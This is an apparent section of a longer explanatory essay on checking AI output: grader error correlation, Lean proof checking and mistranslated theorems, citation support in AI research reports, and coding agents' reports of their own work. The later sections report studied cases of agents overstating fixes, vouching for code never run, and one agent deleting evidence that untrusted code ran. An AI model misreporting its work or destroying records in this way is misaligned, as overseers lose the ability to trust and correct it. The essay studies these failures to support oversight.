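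A second grader can help much less if it tends to miss the same faulty steps as the first. Suppose each grader misses 10% of faulty steps. Out of 1,000 faulty steps, the first misses 100. If the second grader's misses are unrelated to the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all faulty steps get past both. If it misses 60 of the 100, 6% get past both. Each grader's own miss rate is 10% in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, an overseer has to give both graders the same faulty steps and count how many neither catches.

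The same arithmetic applies to a grader and the model it grades. If the grader learned from similar text and shares the model's misconceptions, a 10% miss rate measured on errors from many sources is a poor guide to how many of that model's errors the grader will miss.

Requiring graders to agree doesn't remove the errors they share either. To identify redundant steps in solutions, Nie and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as graders and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This filters out mistakes that only one grader makes, but if all three make the same mistake, the wrong label is kept. They also used only questions that were easy for the model under study, because redundant steps are hard to identify reliably in solutions to harder questions.

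Choosing a very different grader is difficult because more accurate models make more similar errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. A weaker model might make more distinctive errors, but it would also miss more mistakes in the solutions it grades. When Wang, Li and colleagues used a small scorer to choose among a larger model's solutions, it did worse than a simple majority vote.

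It is better to ask graders for evidence that doesn't depend on their judgement. A grader that rejects the cosine rule can give 30° as a counterexample, and the overseer can confirm the objection with a calculator, even if the grader is unreliable or was trained on the same data as the model that wrote the solution. An approval is harder to confirm, because no single example proves a general rule. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) therefore takes step labels from formal verification, in which a program checks each inference against fixed rules.

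## Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, in which every inference must follow from stated axioms and definitions by fixed rules. Writing proofs in that much detail used to take experts years. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents used the proof assistant Lean to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November they needed only 30 hours.

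Suppose somebody wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means "twice some whole number". The two numbers are 2m and 2n, and the proof must supply a number k such that 2m + 2n = 2k. It supplies m + n and cites the distributive law. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, confirms that the law applies to these terms and accepts the step. If the proof supplied m × n instead, no rule would lead to the equation and the kernel would reject the proof.

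The rest of Lean helps people find proofs and fill in details. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that nobody has to trust those parts, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

Kernel checking is the strongest local check available. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof and however plausible the theorem is, so the check doesn't depend on knowing whether the theorem is true or on trusting the model. If a step that the theorem depends on fails, the theorem stays unproved. Unlike the AI graders of informal proofs, the kernel was not trained on the same text as the model, so it does not share misconceptions with the model. The check also finds mistakes that human reviewers missed. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, the company Axiom Math found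 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

### When the kernel is wrong

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but it passed because the kernel skipped a check on one part of certain definitions, and the proof had an ill-formed expression there.

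An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the proof, because the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug. By the same arithmetic as for two graders, two checkers with unrelated bugs should rarely fail on the same proof, but this holds only if nobody is looking for a proof that gets past both. Someone who is looking needs to find only one case where both fail, so miss rates measured on honest mistakes are a poor guide to whether the checkers would catch a proof built to fool them.

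The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with a specialised AI had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker helps, as long as it is up to date.

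Lean has since added four more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is free of contradictions. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Con-leche's developer, Breitner, adds in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody had asked it to.

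### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Around 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), these three did not. The withdrawals were therefore not a failure of formal checking. In a formal version of the argument, Lean's kernel would have rejected the line after the wrong sign because it did not follow.

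OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Retraction Watch lists "corrected statements" and repaired proofs among the changes. A kernel can't detect a wrong statement if its formal version is provable. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* likewise says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody meant.

### A Goldbach theorem that anyone can prove

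The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. For an even number n, a faithful formal version requires primes p and q such that

p + q = n

Suppose somebody writes this instead:

(p + q) − n = 0

The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but not in Lean's natural numbers. These have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and the second condition holds whenever p + q is no larger than n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it for every even number from 6 up. For n = 20, the calculation is 6 − 20 = 0. This makes the formal statement provable in one line, although the famous problem it was meant to express is still open.

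Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this principle to construct a misleading theorem. The theorem is true, so it correctly passed six kernel checks. But in a test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 added up to the number being tested only when that number was 6.

An impossible hypothesis has the same effect. Any claim about all even primes greater than 2 is true, because there are none. As with the two meanings of "temperature", the wording looks right and the problem is in the definitions.

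Other misstatements eventually attract attention because they make the theorem false, so nobody can prove it. Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove can go unnoticed, because the proof succeeds.

A low rate of translation errors is therefore less reassuring to an overseer, because errors can be more common among the proved statements than among all those attempted. Suppose an AI system attempts 1,000 formal statements of hard open problems. In 950 the translation is faithful, and in 50 an error has made the theorem trivial. The system proves a tenth of the faithful ones, which is 95, and all 50 of the trivial ones. About a third of the 145 proved statements are then mistranslated, compared with 5% of those attempted.

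Sometimes the selection works in the overseer's favour. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for exotic groups that Lean's main library doesn't yet contain. Xena reports that nobody is known to have checked them all carefully, and considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that they are right. That makes sense for this theorem because a wrong definition would usually leave a real group off its list of all finite simple groups, which would make the theorem false. The proof is much weaker evidence against a definition loose enough to let in groups that don't belong.

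### How often the meaning changes

In the best count from the OpenAI release, Xena found that the Lean code for around 38 of 290 results, or 13%, did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and some of the code was probably just unfinished. The 13% therefore measures how often "comes with Lean code" overstates what a kernel has checked, not how often translating a theorem into Lean distorts it.

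Partial code may also explain why published counts disagree. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives 42% for complete Lean proofs, while Quanta gives about a third. Four days after the release, Leech et al. also noted that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that people had still not checked this systematically, though it had no reason to expect failures.

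Quality varies greatly between systems. Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the result as "riddled with errors". A few months later, experts were satisfied with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Xena recommends putting four questions to any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied them to the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages:

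| Question | What answers it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the formal statement match the written one? | A reader who knows the subject and Lean | 13 written statements claimed more than the files prove |
| Does the code compile? | Lean | 2 files failed under the newest version |
| Does the proof use only the stated axioms? | Lean | 8 theorems listed an axiom that the pages left out |
| Does another kernel agree? | Other checkers | Six kernels accepted all 26 files |

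This is a self-audit of one small site, so the numbers don't generalise. Still, the most serious discrepancies came from the question that needed a human reader. The extra axiom was a harmless side effect of a change in Lean's library.

The third question matters because Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and because authors can add their own axioms. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI proofs with deliberately misleading ones. It recommends checking them with comparator, a tool that compares the submitted theorem with a statement the overseer supplies. This prevents a model from changing the theorem unnoticed. The overseer's statement still has to be right, which is easiest to ensure before anyone has a proof to defend.

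An expert can often read the formal statement quickly, but not always. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Trying particular cases helps. For example, anyone who evaluates the false Goldbach condition at 20 sees at once that 3 + 3 is not 20. Another method is to have someone who hasn't seen the original English statement translate the formal one back into English, then compare the two English versions, although that translation can also be wrong.

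### A correct formal proof of a faulty argument

Even a faithful statement with a valid formal proof leaves the written argument unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this fact, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is wrong, since at x = 0 it equals −1 and the polynomial equals 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. The model silently used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof.

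The usual procedure makes this more likely, because the model keeps revising until Lean accepts a proof, and the test doesn't require that proof to resemble the original. Continuation labels can hide a bad step in the same way.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in a more important case. In 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and it published a paper along with the Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest lemma in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. A second bound differs in both its form and its proof. These differences don't cast doubt on the theorem, which the kernel has checked, and the researchers don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to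 reuse the paper's m + 4 lemma can't cite the Lean code for it.

A formal proof of an AI's answer does not verify the reasoning trace that accompanies it. To use the steps in the trace as checkpoints, someone has to formalise each one and confirm that the formal version matches the original.

### Confirming a proof and understanding it

Checking a proof with a kernel also does little to explain the theorem. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for volunteers to formalise one of his proofs, which he still had doubts about. Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof without fully understanding it.

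STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because people can now use AI to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the area. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* cites the practical concern that speakers won't be able to answer basic questions about their own papers. Every submission must now include a 20-to-30-minute video in which a human author explains the work.

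The video is not used to establish that the result is correct. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* forbid authors to use it to fix an error or supply a missing proof, but allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The video is a fairly weak test of understanding, and easier to fake than a live conversation. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, and viewers can't question a recording, so a diligent author could rehearse an explanation they only half understand.

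An overseer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs to understand its statement but not its machine-checked proof. Someone who understands the statement can notice when a theorem presented as Goldbach's conjecture is actually a claim that is easier to prove.

### Formal checks on ordinary reasoning

A program that can check every inference in a proof might also check a medical or legal argument, once somebody has translated the argument into a formal language.

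A modest version is typed chain-ofthought, in which each quantity in a trace gets a type, such as "pencils" or "pencils per box", and a program accepts a step only if the types fit. In the earlier problem, where a shop has 5 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 7, the program would reject adding 5 boxes to 12 pencils per box. But it would accept the actual mistake, 60 pencils + 7 pencils = 67 pencils, because the types fit. Catching that mistake requires a rule that sales reduce stock, and a correct reading of the question to know that the rule applies.

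A more ambitious version translates whole steps into logic. Suppose a model reviews a contract and writes, "The delivery was late, so the buyer may cancel." In formal terms this might become:

1. The delivery was 9 days late.
2. If a delivery is more than 7 days late, the buyer may cancel.
3. So the buyer may cancel.

A program can confirm that the third line follows from the first two. More usefully, the model had to write the second line, which the original sentence left out. Norton's procedure for winding back also requires someone to name the assumption behind each inference, and here the formal language enforces that requirement. The overseer can then look up the delivery date in the shipping record and the rule in the contract.

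If the contract specifies 7 business days, the buyer cannot cancel, because 9 consecutive days never contain more than 7 business days. The program still approves the inference because it is valid. The error is in the translation of the contract, and only someone who reads the contract would find it.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could handle translation in general. They prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary computer program will ever finish and which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a universal checker of translations, even for mathematics, where terms are far more precise than "reasonable notice" or "serious side effect". Because the result concerns the worst case, a careful reader may still be able to translate a single clause of a contract.

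A scorer trained on step labels from formal verification is still a learned grader, so the kernel does not guarantee that its score for a step in plain English is correct.

Formal checking of ordinary reasoning works best where the rules are already close to formal, as in tax calculations, timetables or computer code. In most other arguments, the weak points are premises such as "the delivery was 9 days late", and checking them requires a record of what happened.

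## Research reports with cited sources

AI research tools, often called deep research agents, search the web, read what they find, and write a report that links its claims to sources. Suppose a report contains the sentence "The drug halved deaths" and cites a paper about a clinical trial. To check the sentence, a reader has to split it into single claims, restore any missing context, find the paper, and judge whether it supports each claim.

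| Claim | What settles it |
| --- | --- |
| The cited paper exists | The journal's website or a library catalogue |
| It reports 12 deaths among 400 treated patients and 24 among 400 others | The paper's results |
| The ratio of the death rates is 0.5 | Arithmetic: 3% ÷ 6% |
| The absolute difference is 3 percentage points | Arithmetic: 6% − 3% |
| The drug caused the difference | The trial's design, together with background theory |

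A reader can settle the first four claims without trusting the tool or knowing whether the drug works. The ratio and the absolute difference come from the same counts, but "halved" sounds more dramatic than "three fewer deaths for every 100 patients treated."

### Whether the drug caused the difference

The counts aren't enough to establish the last claim. Suppose that the drug has no effect, that 2% of patients under 60 and 10% of older patients die, and that doctors chose who received it. If they gave it to 350 younger patients and 50 older ones, about 7 and 5 of them would die, or 12 in all. If the other group had 200 patients of each kind, about 4 and 20 would die, or 24 in all. These totals match those in the paper.

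Random assignment makes such an imbalance unlikely, so the reader needs to know how the researchers formed the groups. The reader also needs to know whether both groups otherwise received the same care, and whether the researchers counted patients who dropped out. These details are usually in the paper or its protocol.

Chance can affect the result of even a well-run trial. With so few deaths, the usual 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.25 to 0.99, so the data fit anything from a three-quarters reduction to almost none. Whether a reader believes the drug halves deaths then depends on background theory. If the drug blocks a process known to kill these patients, a large effect is plausible. If nobody can think of a way for it to work, chance is a more likely explanation. Two readers can therefore agree on the first four claims and disagree on the fifth, even if they agree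 on how to analyse the data.

### Splitting text into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, established the approach of checking long texts in pieces. They had AI systems write biographies of 183 people, split each biography into short "atomic facts", and paid people to check every fact against Wikipedia. A system's score was the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the citations did not help readers tell them apart.

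The score weights every fact equally. That is tolerable for biographies, but in the drug example "the cited paper exists" would count as much as "the drug caused the difference". The score also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE, a 2024 method, replaced Wikipedia with a search engine. SAFE also rewrote each fact to make sense on its own. Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but many current checkers still split a text into pieces and then verify each one.

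A claim can change meaning when a program extracts it from its sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a man who expresses support for government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. The program might extract only "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker could then find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was true.

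The researchers measured how often missing context matters, using four splitters, including SAFE's, on answers from Microsoft Copilot. An AI model added all the missing context to each claim, and they searched for evidence on both the short and full versions. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine. For another 7% to 10%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the full one. For example, a web page about a building designer called Miller would support "Miller has been described as an architect", even if the original sentence called a different Miller the architect of an immigration policy.

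Splitters also lose information. VeriScore, one of the four, produced claims that covered only 56.1% of the checkable details in the text, compared with 87.4% for SAFE. A checker can't test details that the splitter drops, and a study that evaluates the checker on the same claims will miss them too. In *GANDR* (2026), two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims from legal answers without seeing the tool's verdicts. The tool had flagged 87.5% of the claims they thought needed attention. But the tool had also split the answers into claims, so that figure excludes any problems in the parts it dropped.

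In the drug example, suppose the trial covered adults in hospital with pneumonia and counted deaths within 30 days. Replacing "the drug" with its name makes the sentence readable on its own, but a checker still doesn't know which patients or deaths it is about. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the general point that resolving references doesn't specify the population, the measure or the time interval. The survey covers 121 works and found no criterion in them for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

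A practical remedy is to keep the qualifiers attached, as *TriQua* (2026) does by storing each fact with its conditions. The drug claim then becomes "Among adults in hospital with pneumonia, the death rate within 30 days was half as high in the treated group". Splitting it further would gain nothing. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags could be split until it yields "California exists". A sensible place to stop splitting is where one record or calculation can settle the claim.

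### How often the source supports the claim

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, is about something else, or is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested for all three in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), using reports by 14 models on 130 research questions. Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Checking that a link leads to a page on the right topic therefore tells a reader little about whether the page supports the claim.

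The researchers also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. Support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. The figures don't mean that the remaining claims were false, because an AI judge failed a claim if the source contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge unsure. The researchers had calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements. The audit also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover.

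An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), put 303 questions to nine public systems and recorded which sources each statement cited and, separately, which sources supported it. In GPT-5's deep research mode, 79.1% of citations pointed to a source that supported the statement, compared with 31.4% in its ordinary search mode. These numbers are rough too, because the AI judge's decisions correlated only 0.62 with human ones. Other methods give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%.

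It helps to judge separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. For example, "The drug halved deaths" might be true even if the link leads to a paper about another drug. *CompareDR* (2026) requires its checker to give both verdicts. The checker may not count support from other sources in a citation's favor, or treat a page that failed to load as evidence against the claim.

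Many errors arise when a tool combines sources. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research tools in which some agents search, others take notes and an orchestrator writes or assembles the report. They compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had been given. Errors included missing citations as well as invented facts. Agents that summarised one document at a time made errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In one of the tools, AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62.0% of sentences. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were inventions.

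The researchers then gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of another agent's notes and told it not to use uncited information. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by about 5 percentage points. An overseer can likewise check claims against the original document, since comparing the report only with the notes would miss any error the report copied from them.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

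A program can easily search a source for a number, but a match doesn't show that the source supports the claim. The number 12 might appear in the drug paper as a page number, a dose or the deaths in a subgroup. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. They labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

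Their own checker also tests whether the surrounding words identify the right result. It approved 85 of the claims, only about a quarter, and human annotators could trace 78 of those (92%) to the right source. Most of the claims it didn't approve were also traceable, 57% in one sample and 72% in another, so an overseer who treated "not verified" as "false" would reject more good numbers than bad ones. An AI verifier found more of the good numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

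Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, built a similar check into a system that answers questions about company finances. They tested it on 1,000 questions that each need at least two calculations, with evidence from tables and text. One version retrieved evidence and answered in a single call to the model. The other planned its searches, wrote a candidate answer and passed it to a checker. With a large enough budget, it could also write more candidates or repair a rejected one.

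The checker confirms that the citations exist, that the numbers come from the cited evidence, and that the arithmetic, units, company and period are right. It does not see the correct answer. Both versions used the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini, under 14 limits on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. An input token counted as about a sixth of an output token because input is cheaper.

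| Token limit | Single call: correct | Plan and check: correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the second version used up its budget on planning before it could write an answer. With limits of 1,500 tokens or more, it stayed 3 to 5 points ahead. At the prices in the paper, a limit of 1,500 tokens caps spending at less than one US cent per question, and a limit of 42,000 caps it at about 19 cents. The researchers recorded what each version actually spent but did not analyse it.

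The checker probably contributed little to the lead. At 1,500 tokens the system had one attempt and no repairs, so the checker could reject an answer but not improve it. The lead at that budget must come from better searches or some other difference. The lead hardly grew when larger budgets allowed more attempts and repairs.

The study doesn't report how often an answer that passes is wrong, which is the more important number for an overseer. Some wrong answers would pass easily, because correct arithmetic and matching units don't guarantee the right formula, as in the earlier pencil problem. For example, a model might calculate profit growth by dividing the increase by the later year's profit instead of the earlier year's.

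### True claims that mislead

A report can pass every check on its individual claims and still give the wrong impression. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) calls content misleading if it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported.

A text can mislead through the order of its claims even when each claim is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested whether evaluators notice this by rearranging the events in summaries of books and television episodes. In one example, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke her partner's violence, when the violence actually came first. The test measured how often an evaluator scored a true summary above a rearranged one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore, which splits a text into separate facts and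 so discards their order, scored 50.45%. A model that read the whole text did best, but reached only 64.23%. The models were small or are now old, but a stronger model would have the same trouble if it saw only the separate facts.

Omissions are harder to detect because there is no sentence to check. Min and colleagues acknowledged this, giving the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that includes her removal from the line of succession but leaves out how she regained her place and became queen. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that which facts are omitted matters as well as how many. True facts can mislead when their caveats or the opposing evidence are left out.

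Suppose a second, larger trial of the drug found 118 deaths among 2,000 treated patients and 120 among 2,000 others. Together, the two trials give 130 deaths among 2,400 treated patients and 144 among 2,400 others, a death-rate ratio of about 0.9. A report that cites only the first trial still passes on all four claims that a reader can check with the paper and arithmetic.

AI tools miss a lot of the literature. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. An earlier human review had found 102 such articles. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. Together they found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

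Much of the gap came from paywalls, blocked access and old articles that exist online only as scanned images. When the researchers logged in through a university library, one tool went from 42 articles to 82 and another from 15 to 79. Tools with the same restrictions will tend to miss the same articles, so running several of them is a poor test for omissions.

The framing of a question can also determine what a tool leaves out. Many questions in the DeepTRACE audit were worded to favor one side of a debate, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. The deep research systems presented only one side in 55% to 95% of their answers to such questions.

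Requiring a report to state what it covers can make omissions checkable. If the report says "These are all the completed trials of the drug in the public registry," somebody can test that claim by searching the registry, and finding one completed trial that the report left out is enough to refute it. The claim doesn't guarantee completeness, because some trials are never registered.

### Several citations to one trial

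A report may cite the trial paper, a hospital press release and two news articles for the claim that a drug halved deaths. If the press release and articles got the result from the paper, the four citations amount to one piece of evidence.

Three separate trials can be much stronger evidence than three articles about one trial. Suppose a reader gives a drug a 20% chance of working, and a positive result is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. One positive trial raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%, and three articles about that trial leave the probability at 50%. Three separate trials with the same result would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and raise the probability to 94%.

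Copying also spreads mistakes. In the FActScore study, Perplexity wrote that a 2014 film had won its director various awards for a debut. Wikipedia contained the same sentence, but its table listed only one such award, and the news article it cited didn't support more than one. A reader who counted Perplexity and Wikipedia as two independent sources would have had no good evidence for the claim.

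None of the citation audits measures copying directly. DeepTRACE comes closest with "source necessity", the share of a report's listed sources needed to support every statement that the full list supports. It ranged from 5.5% to 87.5% across the deep research systems. A low figure shows that many sources are redundant, but sources can be redundant without being copied. Two independent trials with the same result would look redundant, although the second is valuable evidence. A press release that adds one minor detail would count as necessary, even if it copied everything else.

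To tell whether sources are independent, a reader has to trace each one to the origin of its information. Trial registration numbers make this easy when the sources give them. Otherwise, identical figures are a useful clue that sources share an origin, since two separate trials would seldom both report 12 deaths among 400 patients in one group and 24 among 400 in the other. A shared mistake is a stronger clue, because independent sources agree when they are accurate but rarely contain the same misprint.

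Sources can also be partly dependent. Two trials with different patients provide more evidence than one, but if both used the same faulty method to assign patients to groups, they may be wrong for the same reason. The reader therefore has to compare how the researchers ran the trials as well as where the numbers came from. AI graders that share misconceptions pose the same problem.

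## A model's account of its own actions and reasons

Unlike a research report, which cites documents that somebody else wrote, a coding agent's report on its own work often has no source but the agent itself. Suppose a booking website shows some customers their appointments a day early. After an hour's work, an agent reports: "I ran the tests and they passed. The bug is fixed. I changed the display function because it caused the fault." The developer did not watch the agent and has to decide whether to accept its work.

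| Claim | What can settle it | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent ran the tests and they passed | A log of commands and output that the agent cannot edit | Whether the tests cover the fault |
| The bug is fixed | Recreating the conditions in which customers saw the wrong date | Conditions nobody tried |
| The display function caused the fault | Experiments on the program | Why the agent chose that function |
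| The agent changed it for that reason | Repeated runs of the agent with different information | How the model reached its choice on this occasion |

The last sentence of the agent's report needs two rows, because it makes one claim about the program and another about the agent.

Coding agents' reports on their own work often contain false or unsupported claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of the work and found at least one such claim in 37% of them. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so the rate may differ for company software.

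### Whether the tests ran

The developer can compare this claim with output that the agent cannot edit, as with the log entry "All 212 tests passed" in the discussion of Neurath's layers. Agents seem to invent test runs fairly rarely. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment with four coding agents, the logs of two agents showed a test run before the final message in all 288 steps. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small programming jobs in which a shortcut would look like a finished job. In 12 runs, most set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

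In many documented errors, the agent misdescribes work that it really did. In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent reported that it had added a tooltip in seven places on a website. In one of those places, a chart button, it had imported the tooltip's code but never displayed the tooltip. Another agent ran a program that looks for mistakes in code, kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and reported "All clean." The line shows that the check ran, but the program can print it even when it has found errors, and a later check did find one.

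An agent can also report a real result that came from a different version of the code. After submitting a fix, one agent described a website as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the older version, which was still running. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found four reports in which agents vouched for code that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

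An agent may destroy evidence of its actions if it can edit the records. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied agents that ran code they should not have trusted. In two trials, one agent deleted or overwrote the file that showed the code had run, and only a separate log of the file system preserved the evidence. Some final reports falsely denied that the code had run, but more of them left out the security problem. Only 13 final reports mentioned it, although agents recognised a risk at some point in 46 of the 62 trials in which the code ran.

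Admissions of failure look more reliable than claims of success. All nine unsupported reports in *AgentSWE* claimed that the work was complete, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The sample is small, and even if 13% of such admissions were false, all 21 would be accurate about one time in 20. Still, a developer with limited time should probably check claims of completion first.

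### Whether the bug is fixed

Suppose the booking website has 40 tests, all of which use London time, and the wrong dates appear only for customers in Auckland. The tests passed before the agent changed anything, when the fault was present, so passing them again is almost no evidence that the fault is gone. A useful test would create a morning appointment in Auckland, fail on the old code and pass on the new code.

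This kind of error was by far the most common among the 339 false or unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues classified. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and 13% misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check. The claims came from sessions in which a user objected and the agent admitted the problem, so the percentages cover only errors that someone noticed.

In one case, an agent tried to fix a plugin that froze when a program started. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the rest of the program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without freezing, but it froze the next time the user tried it. In another case, an agent added instructions to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The instructions called a routine that discarded every command it received because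 each began with a comment. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared.

Agents often write some of their own tests, as the tasks in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* required. The developer then has the same problem as the AI judges that ran only the test cases chosen in a debate. One agent reported that its single test passed, which may have been true, but its code failed all three of the researcher's hidden tests. Hidden tests are a better checkpoint because the agent can't choose them, but they too cover only the conditions that somebody thought of.

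An agent could avoid these errors by reporting less. Yang and colleagues point out that training that rewards only the absence of false claims favours leaving things out. They suggest evaluating three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting. For the plugin, an accurate report would give the result of the test with the stand-in and add that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the full program.

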